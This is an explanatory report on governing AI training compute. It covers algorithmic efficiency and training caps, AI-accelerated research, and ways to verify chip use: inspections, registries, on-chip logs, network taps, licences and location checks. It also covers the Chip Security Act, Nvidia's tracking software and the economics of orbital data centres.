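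Estimates vary widely on how fast the computation needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-examines, found that it halved every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives yearly factors of 2 to 6, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar ability and finds factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but warns that the method is unreliable because there is so little data. Scher and colleagues assume a factor of about 3 in their draft treaty, which is near the bottom of most of these ranges, so their cap might fail sooner than they expect.

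A separate figure often cited in discussions of AI progress is the fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) found to be about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

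That is the price of running a finished model, and it depends on competition between companies as well as on technology. When a model first reaches a new level of performance, the price of that performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before rivals catch up. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

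A developer can make answers cheaper by spending more on training, using far more data than usual to train a small model until it matches a larger one. A regulator who used the 13-fold figure to predict how long a training cap would last could therefore be badly wrong.

### How long a fixed cap would last

Suppose that governments set a cap 100 times below the computation that a dangerous system needs. If efficiency improves by a factor of f each year, the number of years until a run at the cap could produce that system is

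t = ln(100) / ln(f)

The gap closes in about 4.2 years with a factor of 3 a year, and in about 11.4 years with a factor of 1.5. The table also shows when a run at the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP could match GPT-6 Astra, which took about 940 times as much computation. GPT-6 Astra is only a reference point, since nobody knows how much a superintelligence would need.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | A 100-fold gap closes in | A run of 10^24 FLOP matches GPT-6 Astra in |
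|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 17 years |
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

If training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a cap ten times lower lasts only about two years longer. Slowing that improvement to 1.5-fold a year makes any cap last 2.7 times as long, which is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as training.

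How quickly a site could shrink depends on how fast efficiency improves. If a dangerous run took 10^26 FLOP today, it would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the run would need fewer than 10,000 chips after one year and about 1,000 after three. At 1.5-fold a year, reaching 1,000 chips would take more than eight years. A site that small would have cooling equipment that looked like a hospital's, so inspectors would have to rely on records of chips.

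### Do better methods depend on large experiments?

All of this assumes that efficiency would keep improving under a ban. It might not, if researchers need large training runs to find better methods or to benefit from them.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers some evidence that gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on the size of the training run. By its extrapolations, two changes account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both changes save a larger share of the computation in larger runs. Part of the measured improvement may therefore have come from developers making their runs bigger, and a laboratory that could not exceed 10^24 FLOP would gain less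 than the published averages suggest.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought considers a related question, whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly without more hardware. He accepts that many methods work better at larger scales, and gives the hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. But he thinks AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and that training runs don't grow enough in that time to exaggerate it much. If he is right, most of the gains they now measure are real improvements in method and would continue without larger runs.

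Davidson's conclusion depends on a guess about what companies do, and he asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right. The conclusion is also less reassuring for someone trying to evade a ban than for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because the company could keep training at its present scale. The violator might have to work at a scale hundreds of times smaller, where the imagined design would lose most of its benefit.

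Researchers also need chips to test ideas, even when each test is small. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a ban cut research compute to a tenth and labour stayed the same, progress would slow to about 35% of its former speed. A 3-fold yearly improvement would fall to about 1.5-fold, and the 100-fold gap would take nearly 12 years to close. Tadepalli concludes that the importance of experiments is a reason for rules that restrict research compute.

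A cap on the size of individual training runs would not by itself limit the number of smaller experiments. A company with 100,000 H100s could give up its largest run and still complete about 35,000 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each in 100 days. Under the draft treaty, a run of that size needs no approval, though inspectors would monitor the chips and other articles would restrict the research. The dispute over scale therefore matters most for how a ban is designed. A training cap would slow discoveries directly if they depend on the size of the largest run, but if they depend on the total number of experiments, governments would also have to control what researchers do with permitted chips.

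### Reinforcement learning and inference

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and until recently this took most of the computation. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Companies used reinforcement learning to create reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering and so use more inference per question.

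Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models drove the acceleration. Some of the most important recent progress has therefore come from further training after pre-training and from longer reasoning.

A cap on pre-training alone would miss that progress. A company could stop pre-training just below the cap, or start with a model someone else had published, and then use as much computing power as it liked for reinforcement learning. California's law avoids this by adding later training to the original total, and the draft treaty sets a separate limit for further training.

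A law limiting training has to define which computation counts. In reinforcement learning, chips can spend more time generating attempts, which is inference, than changing the model's weights. If regulators counted only the weight changes, they could miss most of the computation. A company might also have one model write millions of worked solutions and train a second model on the best of them. Training the second model could take little computation even though producing the solutions took an enormous amount. To count that computation, inspectors would need to know where the training data came from.

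Inference by ordinary users is harder still to limit, because every question to a chatbot requires it. By a standard approximation, a model needs two FLOP per active parameter to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and the chips running it achieve 10% of their maximum speed. The 29,000 H100s that could train it with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days could then run about 290,000 copies, each producing 50 tokens a second. A cluster that had finished training a model could therefore run a very large AI workforce without starting another training run.

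Inference capacity is also growing faster than a count of chips would suggest. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing speed could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A registry that recorded only each chip's FLOP per second would not show that increase.

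Inference does not need one large site either, since it takes little bandwidth. If running existing models became enough to make dangerous progress, limiting site size would do little to stop it.

### Training one model at several sites

Training one model at several sites has been inefficient because the links between them are slow, but newer methods reduce how often the sites need to communicate. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine what the copies have learned. Engineers can also compress the messages and keep the chips working while data travels between sites. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation, and the waste usually grows with the number of copies. Companies have a lawful reason to accept this waste, because a single power connection may be too small for the model they want to train.

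Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that Sevilla and Troynikov, in a 2025 assessment for Epoch AI, found it technically feasible to link the largest data centres for a single training run. Their example had 23 sites, 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and a total power draw of 10 gigawatts. Apart from Amazon's site in Indiana, every site in Epoch's present list of data centres uses less than a tenth of that power for its computers.

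Those 23 sites would draw an average of more than 400 megawatts each, so inspectors could easily find them all. A law that limited only the size of each site would not stop such a network. A cap on the total computation used to train one model would cover it, but inspectors would need to show that the sites were training the same model.

Small sites are harder to find. Rahman's simulation suggests that training above proposed caps may be possible using clusters that each fall below proposed registration limits, though chip tracking and whistleblowers could restore much of governments' ability to detect it. A distributed run still needs at least as many chips as an equally efficient run at one site, and usually more. Distributing a run therefore hinders a search for buildings much more than a search for missing chips. Better algorithms hinder both, because they reduce the number of chips a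 violator needs.

### When AI speeds up the research

AI systems now do some of the research that makes later systems more efficient. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much this has accelerated progress at Anthropic. It examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

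METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

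The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic said that the information could help other developers move faster.

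There were earlier signs of acceleration. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, analysed Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only part of research, but Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the assumptions behind this calculation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk, but agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe.

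If overall progress doubled in speed, efficiency gains would have to speed up even more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model's ability depends on both the amount of training compute and how efficiently developers use it. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to provide all the extra progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that efficiency is improving two to three times as fast as before. If it used to improve 3-fold a year, it would now improve between 9-fold and 27-fold a year, and the 100-fold gap would close in 1.4 to 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

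Those dates depend on Anthropic's gains helping someone who trains at or below the cap, and on a ban not slowing the research. Tadepalli disputes METR's 80% figure for AI's share of the acceleration, and puts it below 50% after allowing for the extra chips a company has reason to give its researchers for experiments as they become more productive. If that is right, a ban that took away research chips would remove more of the acceleration than METR's figure implies.

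AI labour could still make up for much of the loss. Cotra thinks AI may be making Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast, although the figure could be much higher or lower. In the model Tadepalli uses, ten times the labour with a tenth of the research compute gives about 1.3 times the original rate of progress. With a hundredth of the compute, the rate falls to 45% of the original, and the 100-fold gap takes about nine years to close. The model may overestimate how fast a project with few chips would progress, because AI researchers need chips to run on and faster thinking is of little use if nobody can test the ideas.

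A ban on new training would leave existing models available to help with research. Unless governments also restricted that research or the chips available for it, a cap could lose its effect from its first day at the faster rate that AI-assisted research allows. *The Closing Window* warns that regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

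If training algorithms became 9 times more efficient each year, the draft treaty's cap on training runs would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about two years to keep the same margin of safety. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could complete a 10^22 FLOP run in less than three weeks, so governments would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips or stop the research that makes training more efficient.

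## How permitted computing could be supervised

Under a strict training cap, most AI chips would still be used to answer users' questions, run permitted experiments and train small models. Even if owners had declared every chip and inspectors knew every site, the inspectors would have to find out whether some of the chips were secretly training a forbidden model. Few companies or armies would let foreigners read their code, data and model weights to check.

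### How much work a violator would have to hide

The basic method is compute accounting, which resembles a financial audit. A site's chips can do a limited amount of work in a month. The owner declares what the chips did, and inspectors check that the declarations are true and account for nearly all of the chips' time. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a site passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few to carry out a violation.

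What counts as "nearly all" depends on the cap. The table shows what share of the chip time a forbidden run would take at a site with 100,000 H100s, again assuming 40% utilisation.

| Size of the run | Spread over 100 days | Spread over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29% | 8% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.3% | 0.08% |

An inspector enforcing a cap of 10^26 FLOP could rule out a violation at that site even if 5% of the chip time were unexplained. Under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, 17 forbidden runs could go undetected in that 5% over 100 days.

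Honest sites have gaps too, because chips break down and jobs crash or run slowly. A dishonest owner could exploit this by understating a job's speed. If the job could run at 40% of the chips' top speed and the owner reported only 30%, a quarter of the declared time would be free for something else.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, considers rules on the use of thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s would complete about 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so the draft treaty's cap is below the scale the paper considers.

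A violator could also divide a large training run into small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND analysis of the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Its developers could in theory have disguised the work as 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP, a size for which the draft treaty requires no approval. Inspectors would therefore need to check whether any run started from weights that another had produced, and count such runs as one.

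### Registers, inspections and seals

A chip registry gives each chip an identity and tracks it from the factory to its destruction. Ansari thinks governments could set one up with ordinary engineering, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. A number printed on the case is easy to copy, so the identity should belong to the chip itself. It could come from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, but researchers still need to show that this is secure. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose also tracking important components and the customers who use the chips.

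Inspectors would visit each site, count the chips and compare them with the register. They could leave cameras to show whether anyone removed a chip, and put seals on servers and network cabinets to show whether anyone had opened or rewired them. Scher and Thiergart say that inspections could start immediately, and that closer physical access can often make up for monitoring technology that is not yet ready.

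Inspection would be laborious because thousands of sites would need repeated visits. Inspectors might also miss hidden circuits in the chips. Ansari describes a proposed standard for AI audits whose highest level includes short-notice visits and taking sample chips apart, but the standard's designers say nobody can yet carry out such audits.

Registers and seals cannot show what the chips are computing, so inspectors would need other evidence for that.

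### Inside the chip

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that would provide largely separate evidence. One relies on features inside chips, two on devices attached to them, and three on people.

The on-chip layer would build on security features already on some chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential Computing, which Nvidia offers on the H100, runs a program in a protected area designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. A chip with strong versions of both could keep a log of its work. Software approved by both governments could then examine the log and report only whether the work was allowed, so inspectors would learn of a forbidden run without seeing anyone's code.

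Inspectors could learn more from this layer than from any other, but they would have to trust the chip. A government could have its chip designers add a hidden circuit that falsified the log, and Chinese inspectors would worry about this with American chips. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning sample chips and comparing them with their published designs, but this method still needs research. Large training runs would also be difficult to supervise this way because, according to Ansari, Confidential Computing on AI chips does not yet work across many chips at once.

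Owners could also tamper with the chips. Ansari considers three kinds of attacker:

- A company trying to avoid the rules would mostly alter software, which secure boot can help prevent.
- A well-funded group in a permissive country might extract a chip's secret key by measuring its power use, or disturb the voltage while the chip checks a licence.
- A state could rewire circuits in a specialised laboratory, or corrupt a whole production run at the factory.

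Ansari argues that rewiring thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state, and that it is enough for tampering to leave traces inspectors can find. These arguments are less reassuring under a low cap, because a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 290 H100s for 100 days.

Chips already in use may lack the necessary features or have weak versions of them. Baker and colleagues say that governments might have to replace these chips, which would be very expensive while so many are in service. The alternative is to attach monitoring equipment to them.

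### Traffic between chips

A network tap is a device that intercepts the data passing between chips. Training a model needs much more of this traffic than answering users does, so a tap could catch an owner who claimed to be serving customers while training a model. Stronger versions would analyse the data in detail to check that it came from the declared program. Both governments would have to examine the tap's design, the inspected government to make sure it could not be used to steal secrets and the inspecting government to make sure the owner could not fool it.

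Engineers could add taps to existing chips, although Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to need redesigned hardware around the chip. One ambitious design puts a secure processor in a sealed case between the chip and the outside world. Opening the case would erase the secret keys inside or permanently disable the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop and test a version for existing chips in less than two years.

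Methods for training a model across distant sites would make taps less useful, because these methods reduce the traffic between sites. Ansari gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained across several sites that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. A violator could try to hide such infrequent exchanges among ordinary messages.

Scher and Thiergart propose a limit on connections between groups of chips. Inspectors would need access to the cables to enforce it, but not to any code. In their example each group has 128 chips. A group of 128 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months, but would need more than 60 years for a run of 10^26. The method therefore suits a loose cap much better than the stricter one in the draft treaty.

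### Power use and repeated work

Supervisors could also use sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how hard the chips are working. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests tamper-detecting meters that engineers could add to existing sites, but points out that a meter cannot show what a chip is calculating. A site could draw the expected amount of power while training an unauthorized model.

Inspectors would check the declared work by repeating some of it. During training, the owner would regularly save a copy of the model's weights and record which data came next. The owner would also give inspectors a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. Inspectors would later choose some saved copies at random, repeat the next steps of training and see whether they arrived at the following copy. Because inspectors already held the hashes, they could detect whether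 the owner had rewritten the records after learning which copies were chosen.

If a fraction f of the declared work is false, the chance that n random samples include at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a violator at the site with 100,000 chips hides a run of 10^26 FLOP among declared jobs over 100 days. The false entries make up 29% of the work, so inspectors who check nine samples have a 95% chance of finding one. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, they would need about a thousand samples. That may still be feasible, because if each sample covered 15 minutes of work by 1,000 chips, a separate cluster of 1,000 chips could repeat them all in about ten days.

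The calculation assumes that false work always fails the test. But rounding can make the same program give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors must allow a small margin of error. A violator might also design code or data to make a forbidden job look like the declared one, and Baker and colleagues list better detection of such disguises as an unsolved problem. Undeclared work would not appear in the samples, so inspectors also need the power readings.

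Anyone who repeats a company's training must have access to its model and data. Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle show that a claim is true without revealing anything else, but Ansari reports that they are too inefficient for training runs of this size. The UN Board suggests neutral data centres that rival governments would build and guard together. Computers there would repeat the training and output only whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to build a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets.

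### Staff and intelligence services

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They could reveal violations that the equipment missed, including tampering with the equipment, and governments could start using them with little preparation.

Whether whistleblowers expose a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 50 members then has a 64% chance of exposure that year, while one with ten members has an 18% chance. A government could reduce the risk of exposure by choosing loyal staff or threatening their families. It might also need fewer people as AI systems take over research.

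Investigators can interview employees and compare their accounts. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors might help but warn that governments could abuse them. Intelligence services can gather evidence without the other side's consent, but their findings are hard to share and other countries may not believe them. Whistleblowers and interviewees could reveal legitimate secrets, so Baker and colleagues want people to report privately and only on narrowly defined matters.

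### Combining the layers

If three layers each had a 30% chance of missing a violation, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. Baker and colleagues combine layers for this reason. But some failures could be connected, because network taps and power sensors both depend on trusted computers to analyse their results. A government that secretly gained control of those computers might defeat both layers.

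Scher and Thiergart considered many of the same methods a year earlier, but put more emphasis on physical access and limits on traffic. They also suggested designing AI systems to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They thought this was feasible for the models of 2024 but might be extremely hard for much more capable ones.

Baker and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart about checking how known chips are used, because they found a plausible answer to every method of cheating they considered. But they too expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, states could get around the on-chip features and attached devices. A treaty that began soon would have to rely mainly on inspectors and informants.

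### Licences that expire

All these methods detect violations, but a time-limited licence could stop a violation. The licence would be a digitally signed message allowing a chip to work for a certain time or number of operations. Without a new licence, the chip would then slow down or stop. Ansari describes one scheme in which an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal speed.

In another design, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each check the licence and control something the chip needs, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Ten thousand such circuits would add less than 1% to the size of an H100, but Ansari doubts that circuits so small would have room for good protection against attack.

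Licences would still work if a government expelled the inspectors, because the chips would stop by themselves when the licences expired. However, a site with 29,000 H100s can reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in a day. To enforce that cap, the authorities would have to renew the site's licences at least daily, so even a short communications failure might halt legitimate work. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow the same site to use monthly licences.

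Whoever issued the licences could misuse them. A government could shut down a rival's economy during a dispute, or threaten to do so to win concessions. Ansari considers this political problem the main objection to remote disablement, since a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, would hold that power. Someone who stole the signing keys could also license chips for forbidden work.

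Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any use of an off-switch. If every licence needed both an American and a Chinese signature, either government could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, each could keep its own chips running however it used them. Ansari describes proposals to require approval from a majority of a larger group of governments. No single country could then shut down another's chips, but Washington and Beijing would have to accept that others could outvote them.

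### Location verification

To check where a chip is, a server sends it an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

d = v × t / 2

Here t is the time for the whole exchange and v is the speed of the signal. The formula halves t because the signal travels both ways. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way. Light covers 1,500 km in that time, or about 1,000 km through optical fibre, where it travels about a third more slowly.

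Such a reply to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away, but not whether it was in Malaysia or Indonesia. Measurements from several servers would narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expects the method to identify the country. Knowing the country is enough for export controls and reveals little about a secret site, but inspectors would need other evidence to identify the building.

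Indirect cables and slow equipment delay the reply, which makes a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer. An honest owner may therefore fail the test and need a visit from inspectors. A smuggler cannot send the signal faster than light, but could extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting this key as the main security problem. If smugglers instead disconnected the chip, the authorities would know that it had stopped answering but not where it had gone.

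Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could cover the necessary area for less than $1 million over several years.

### What is ready now

In an April 2026 survey, Ansari rates how close 20 mechanisms are to being ready for use. Some appear in more than one row because a simple version is ready long before a secure one.

| Readiness | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspection, cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, export controls, reporting of large training runs |
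| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | On-chip counting of operations, proof of how a model was trained, sealed monitoring processors, off-switches |
| Speculative | Approval of each training run by several governments' digital signatures, on-chip limits on networking |

Software that identifies AI training from power use, network traffic and similar measurements also works today if the owner cooperates. Ansari reports an accuracy of 95% across ten types of model. At that rate, the software would misclassify about 500 jobs at a site with 10,000. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works when owners disguise their jobs.

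The tools a treaty between rivals would need most are among the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counting of operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to reach enough of the world's chips. If companies had started in April 2026, they would finish between late 2031 and early 2034. The treaty's drafters assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall more than 400-fold even by the earlier date. Unless restrictions on research slowed that fall, the counters would arrive too late for today's caps to be effective.

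Experts disagree about whether secure hardware for use between rival states is possible. The UN Board heard estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Ansari adds that governments can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

### American law and Nvidia's tracking software

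The United States may soon require a simple form of tracking for exported chips under the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The act is meant to help the agency responsible for export controls, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says has too few resources to follow smuggled chips through many companies and countries.

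Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer and one of the bill's sponsors, told Reuters that he also planned to seek rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a later draft of the Act instead avoided requiring a kill switch and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

Congress weakened the bill in other ways. The original text, published by the House Select Committee on China, required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) allowed a year. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 also allowed a year, and let the Commerce Department choose on-site audits instead of electronic checks. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records a committee vote of 42 to 0.

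In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move the evidence beforehand. The Commerce Department could order surprise visits, since the bill's wording does not rule them out.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the electronic checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

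Engineers have already demonstrated the timing method on H100s (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*). Trade associations want worldwide tests before any legal requirement. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that such tests can't happen if the associations keep opposing deployment. The demonstrations are good evidence that a chip can report its location if nobody has tampered with it, but they don't show that a state's laboratory couldn't extract its key.

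By 9 December 2026 the Act was part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was expected to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The March text of the Act would cover chips that companies export or transfer abroad, but not chips inside the United States, where most of the largest known sites are. It would not limit training.

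On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software, which Nvidia introduced as an optional service in December 2025, runs on a customer's servers and reports on the condition of their chips. It also uses communication delays to judge whether the chips are in authorised places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia said it would also continue to visit customers' sites.

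In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at an Nvidia reseller said that new American export rules were already slowing down honest customers in Malaysia, and that he would gladly use the software if it helped them get approval. Companies may therefore accept some monitoring in return for chips, which is also how the draft treaty is meant to attract countries.

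Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is probably the largest practical trial of chip tracking so far. It covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips Epoch AI has counted. The software's cryptographic check of a chip's identity and software works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, so it excludes the H100. Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence to help customers manage their chips and prove where they are, but an inspector enforcing a training cap would also need to know what the chips were calculating.

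## When could orbital data centres matter for training?

Most proposals for supervising chips rely at some point on inspectors visiting them, which nobody can do in orbit. Orbital data centres would weaken a training cap only if they could carry out large training runs, or enough of the work behind such runs. That requires cheap launches, a way to get rid of heat and fast connections between chips.

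### What companies have planned and launched

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies to American satellites, approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a network of up to one million satellites carrying AI chips. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by November 2035, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. The FCC sets such deadlines so that companies don't hold on to frequencies that others could use. The deadlines are weak evidence of SpaceX's plans, since a single satellite would satisfy the FCC until 2035.

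*FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the satellites would be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km. Each would hold only a small cluster. *Starmind AI1* (Schock, 2026) describes a first design with one rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips and solar panels that supply up to 150 kilowatts. That is enough for about 107 H100s, which each need 1.4 kilowatts on the ground, and newer chips would do more work with the same power. If SpaceX built 100,000 of these satellites by 2035, they would have 15 gigawatts, about as much as all the data centres that Epoch AI now tracks.

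Smith reports that eight other companies have similar plans, though the FCC has so far approved only SpaceX's. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and wants to fly satellites carrying its TPU chips in close formation. The start-up Starcloud hopes to attach large computing modules to a central station.

Very little of this hardware is in space. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (May 2026) lists a 60-kilogram Starcloud test satellite with one H100 and twelve working satellites in China's Three-Body Computing Constellation, which have run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model. One H100 would take about 79 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's cap.

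Schock expects the first Starmind prototypes in 2027 at the earliest. Musk, who runs SpaceX, has promised 10 gigawatts in orbit by the end of that year, according to the Russian news report *SpaceX готовит «звездный разум»* (Васин, 2026). To keep that promise, SpaceX would have to launch about 67,000 satellites of the first design in the same year as the prototypes.

### Sunlight against the price of a launch

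The main attraction of orbit is near-constant sunlight, which a satellite gets by following the line between day and night. Leicht puts the solar energy at about four times what is available on the ground, and Forethought gives a range of three to five times. The owner needs no overnight batteries or grid connection, but has to pay for launch, which cost roughly $1,500 per kilogram in early 2026.

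Forethought compared the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years, about as long as a satellite would last. The chips cost $25.6 billion in every case.

| Where the computing is | Total, $ billion | Everything except chips, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, grid power | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Earth, off-grid with full battery backup | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Earth, own solar panels with gas as backup | 36.8 | 11.2 |
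| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg and equipment 17% lighter | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg and equipment 54% lighter | 30.3 | 4.7 |

Data centres in orbit would cost about the same as those on Earth once launch prices fall to around $100 per kilogram, a fifteenth of the present price. Even at $50 per kilogram, orbit would be only 18% cheaper than the cheapest option on Earth, because chips make up most of the cost and their price is the same everywhere.

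Whether launches become that cheap depends on how often SpaceX can reuse Starship, its largest rocket. Starship has two stages, a booster and an upper stage known as the ship. Forethought's estimate is

cost per kg = (booster cost ÷ its flights + ship cost ÷ its flights + operating cost) ÷ payload

Starship's booster costs about $60 million, its ship costs $30 million, and each flight costs $5 million to operate. If both stages fly ten times with 150 tonnes of cargo each time, a flight costs $14 million, or $93 per kilogram. If SpaceX reuses only the booster, the cost is about $228 per kilogram. SpaceX typically flies the boosters of its smaller Falcon rocket about 15 times, so ten flights is a reasonable target for Starship's booster. The ship is harder to reuse because it re-enters the atmosphere much faster.

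These are SpaceX's costs, and other companies might have to pay much more. Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only cheap provider of heavy launches for several years.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum criticised the estimate in *will we really put data centers in space* for allowing only about $4 per watt for propulsion, steering, laser links and assembly. The commenter estimated that satellite builders now charge around a hundred times as much. The commenter also pointed out that a data centre on Earth can keep running five-year-old chips if they are still useful, whereas a satellite has to come down.

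### Getting rid of heat

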